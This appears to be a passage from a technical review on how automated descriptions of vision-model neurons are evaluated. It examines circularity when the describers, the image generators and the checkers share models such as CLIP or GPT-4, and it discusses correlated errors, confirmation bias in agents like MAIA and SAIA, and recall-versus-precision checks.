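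Generating new images for the final score would remove the part of the rise that comes from chance, but not the generator's regular errors. A description that passed because its images were badly drawn would pass again. The report should also give the share of descriptions the method discarded, because a method that keeps 50 excellent descriptions out of 1,000 has a high average score but leaves most neurons unexplained.

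LINE also selects descriptions by a score close to the one used to evaluate them. Its search maximises mean activation on generated images, and CoSy's MAD is the same mean after subtracting a baseline and rescaling. Compared with the best of LINE's starting concepts, the full search raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the MAD from 3.01 to 3.71. The correlation rose only from 0.045 to 0.047, and on three of the six networks the starting concepts did better. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to having designed the search score to agree with AUC and MAD.

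INVERT is a milder case because it shares a formula with CoSy but no images. It chooses the label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs, which Kopf and colleagues warn may favour it when CoSy reports AUC. INVERT can benefit from AUC's bias towards narrow descriptions, but not from the generator's mistakes. In Kopf and colleagues' comparison, INVERT had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on both networks trained on scenes, but a lower MAD. On one vision transformer, INVERT led on both measures.

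### When the parts contain the same model

CLIP can be used at almost any stage of a neuron test. SDXL encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoders. CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE use CLIP to choose words, and Describe-and-Dissect uses it to compare candidate images with the originals. Kopf and colleagues chose CoSy's prompt by CLIP similarity, and a tester might use CLIP again to check the images.

As a hypothetical example, suppose CLIP confused cellos with violins. A CLIP-based describer could label a violin neuron "cello", a generator that encodes prompts with CLIP could draw violins when prompted for a cello, and a CLIP-based checker could accept the images as cellos. The neuron would respond strongly to them, so the test would support the wrong description. A mistake in only one of these models would be easier to notice, because the neuron wouldn't respond or the checker would reject the images.

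CoSy's results suggest that sharing CLIP with the image generator has no large effect on how description methods rank. INVERT doesn't use CLIP, yet its scores are close to CLIP-Dissect's or higher on most of the networks. FALCON, which uses CLIP to match image crops to web captions, scored poorly. But the comparison covers only four methods, which differ in many other ways, so it can't rule out that sharing CLIP gives a small advantage, or a large one for particular words.

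Kopf and colleagues compared generated images with photographs using CLIP similarity and two other measures, which allows a direct check on the choice of prompt. The close-up prompt scored only 0.01 higher than "photo of [concept]" on CLIP similarity. The two prompts tied at 0.72 on a measure based on a different network, VGG, and "photo of [concept]" did slightly better on Euclidean distance. The choice of the close-up prompt therefore rests on CLIP, although all the differences are tiny.

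A neuron's response is a weaker check on the generator's errors when the network under test is CLIP itself. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) described neurons in CLIP's image encoder using images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also uses a CLIP text encoder to process its prompts. CLIP is trained to match images to texts, so its image encoder may make the same error on a generated image that its text encoder made on the prompt. A generator with a text encoder from another model family would be a better choice for these neurons.

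### When different models make the same mistakes

Replacing a shared model with a different one helps only if the new model fails on different images. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of bad images. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%. If they always fail on the same images, both accept 20%. In general, the share is

$$f^2+\varphi f(1-f),$$

where $f$ is the share that each accepts and $\varphi$ is the correlation between their decisions on bad images.

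The table uses invented rates to show what a second checker adds when only 20% of the generated images are good and each checker accepts 90% of the good ones. An image has to pass both checkers, and the correlation between their verdicts is the same for good and bad images.

| Checkers | Bad images accepted | Good images among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 53% |
| Two, independent errors | 4% | 84% |
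| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 64% |
| Two, identical errors | 20% | 53% |

Detectors from different developers can fail on the same images because they rely on the same cue. Suppose half of the boatless images contain water, and two detectors each mistake 40% of these for boat pictures but make no mistakes on the rest. Each then accepts 20% of boatless images. If their errors were fully independent, both would accept the same image 4% of the time. If their errors are independent only among the water images, both accept 8%. If the prompt was "boat" and 95% of the boatless images contain water, both accept about 15%.

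Vision models may share weaknesses that lead them to make the same errors. Gairola and colleagues found that models from five families all did worse on objects shown with things they don't usually appear with. Kamath and colleagues found that checkers become less accurate on images from newer generators. This drift may cause checkers of a similar age to start failing at about the same time. Neither study measured how often two checkers accept the same bad image.

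A tester can measure how much two checkers' errors overlap by having people pick out 200 bad images and running both checkers on them. If each checker accepts 40, they would have about 8 accepted images in common if their errors were independent, and all 40 if their errors were identical.

A shared mistake is most misleading when it involves something the neuron responds to. If two detectors infer boats from water, the images they accept will contain more water than those they reject. A water neuron will then respond more strongly to the accepted images, as a boat neuron would. If the detectors instead inferred boats from clouds, and the neuron ignored clouds, the mistake would only add noise to the comparison.

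### Agents that propose, draw and judge

The agent MAIA uses one model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, to propose what a neuron detects, write prompts to test the idea and interpret the results. If it proposes that a neuron detects bow ties, it can then choose prompts that favour that description and interpret ambiguous results as support.

To limit this confirmation bias, Rott Shaham and colleagues let MAIA send images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments, so MAIA's hypothesis can't influence the description. But the new instance is the same model MAIA uses, so it will misread a picture in the same ways. MAIA also controls when such a description is requested. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that even with this tool, people had to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions drawn from too few images.

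The main evaluation of MAIA also relied on GPT-4. Each neuron had one description from MAIA, one from MILAN and, for a quarter of the neurons, one from a human expert. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. Another GPT-4 instance then chose, from the whole pool, the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it least. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and often as well as the experts'.

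The common pool keeps a description from relying only on the prompts written for it. But GPT-4 may still write and match prompts better when a related model wrote the description. In a more independent comparison, people judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth for 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour. They chose MAIA's over MILAN's 73% of the time and over an expert's 53% of the time, so MAIA's advantage over MILAN doesn't depend on using GPT-4 as the judge.

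SAIA, the successor to MAIA, adds a test of its own conclusions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used it to find what whole recognition models rely on, such as a vase detector that needs to see flowers. The same procedure could test a neuron:

1. SAIA, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, experiments until it reaches a conclusion.
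2. A separate instance of Claude writes prompts for images that should score high and images that should score low if the conclusion is right.
3. FLUX.1[dev] draws the images, and the model under test scores them.
4. If the two groups don't differ enough, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

The main reported result, the predictiveness score, comes from almost the same test that the agent uses to revise its answers. The score counts how many images come out as predicted, out of ten that should score high and ten that should score low. It improved from round to round, as one would expect given that overlap. One comparison method also benefits from selection, since it runs ten simpler agents and keeps the answer with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA outscored this method too, so choosing the best of several attempts doesn't explain its whole lead.

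Li and colleagues also told GPT-4 how each test model truly behaved and asked which of two descriptions was closer. When the test models relied strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no difference. GPT-4 comes from a different model family than SAIA, so favouritism towards its own family's writing probably doesn't explain this advantage. The study doesn't measure such favouritism, which would require judges from several families to compare the same descriptions.

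A conclusion that is too narrow can also pass the self-test. Li and colleagues built five models that respond to either of two attributes, for example to benches that are wooden or on a beach. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches", the wooden benches it draws will score high, and its other images will score low unless one happens to show a bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in only one of these five models, but in four of another five that needed both attributes at once. An earlier-style agent without the self-test found both attributes in none of the ten models.

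SAIA's conclusions were less predictive for models with unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues attribute this to the underlying language model's assumptions and possibly to confirmation bias. The image generator could also have contributed, since it may tend to put aprons on women. If the language model and the generator share a stereotype, they are less likely to produce an image that contradicts it.

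### Whether dependence is harmless

One defence of these methods is that the describer and the test can safely share a model if their errors are unrelated. This is true, but a shared image generator can cause the same errors in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a describer gives false descriptions to 100 neurons because its generator drew the wrong things. If the test uses a generator with unrelated failures and passes 10% of false descriptions, it approves 10 and rejects 90. If the test uses the same generator as the describer, it may approve all 100.

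The defence also works for errors unrelated to the neuron. If the generator draws lutes when the prompt says "mandolin", and the neuron responds to neither, the description "mandolin" will score low. The same error may make a true description of another neuron score low, but it won't make this false one look right.

Most generator errors may be unrelated to the neuron, but a search selects for images that activate it, so errors that do so can end up in the winning description. LINE scores up to 21 concepts for each neuron. If each concept independently had a 1% chance of producing images that show the wrong thing and happen to activate the neuron strongly, the chance of this happening at least once would be 19%. A tester therefore can't assume that the remaining errors are harmless just because they are rare.

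### Checks from outside the circle

People can do the checking instead of a model, but what they measure depends on which images they see. In a common form of crowdsourced evaluation, workers see the photographs that activate the neuron most and judge whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures recall, the share of the neuron's high-activation images that contain the concept. Tests with generated images can measure precision, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron.

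In the example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two measures.

| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining recall from people with precision from generated images. This would expose the error when a describer calls the water neuron "boat". Water appears in 95% of the generated boat images, so the precision is 0.95. But only 19% of the photographs that activate the neuron contain a boat, so the recall is 0.19 and the F1 score is 0.32. The people judging the photographs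 don't need to know that water is the confound.

Labelled photographs can provide both measures without any model, but only for concepts that someone has labelled. A tester can replace the missing labels with a model's ratings, as in the SigLIP correlation. This removes the generator but makes the result depend on SigLIP's mistakes, and a describer that uses CLIP may make some of the same ones.

The scoring formula can be wrong even when all the labels are right. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 measures, each of which should lower the score. The first deletes half of a concept's labels, and CoSy's AUC and MAD failed it. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad, and CoSy's AUC and MAD fell as they should for at least 99% of neurons. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area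 under the precision-recall curve passed both checks.

They also scored every pairing of neurons and concepts for neurons with known functions, and tested whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, CoSy's AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70. These results support using correlation alongside CoSy, but they don't protect against circularity, because a sound formula will still give a wrong answer if a shared model supplies the wrong labels.

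Artificial neurons are built to detect a chosen concept, so the correct description is known in advance, which makes them a good test of describers and agents. Rott Shaham and colleagues built theirs from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in text, and SAM, a model that outlines them. Li and colleagues built 130 test models, mostly by combining Grounding DINO with SigLIP. But if the detector makes mistakes, the official label may not match what the neuron responds to. For example, if the detector relies on water to identify boats, a neuron built to detect boats will also respond to empty lakes. An agent that answered "boats and open water" would describe the neuron correctly but be marked down because the official label is only "boats". Rott Shaham and colleagues reduced the risk by using simple concepts and confirming that the detector could find them. Testing the detector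 on photographs of empty lakes and boats on land would show whether it also responds to the wrong things, such as water.
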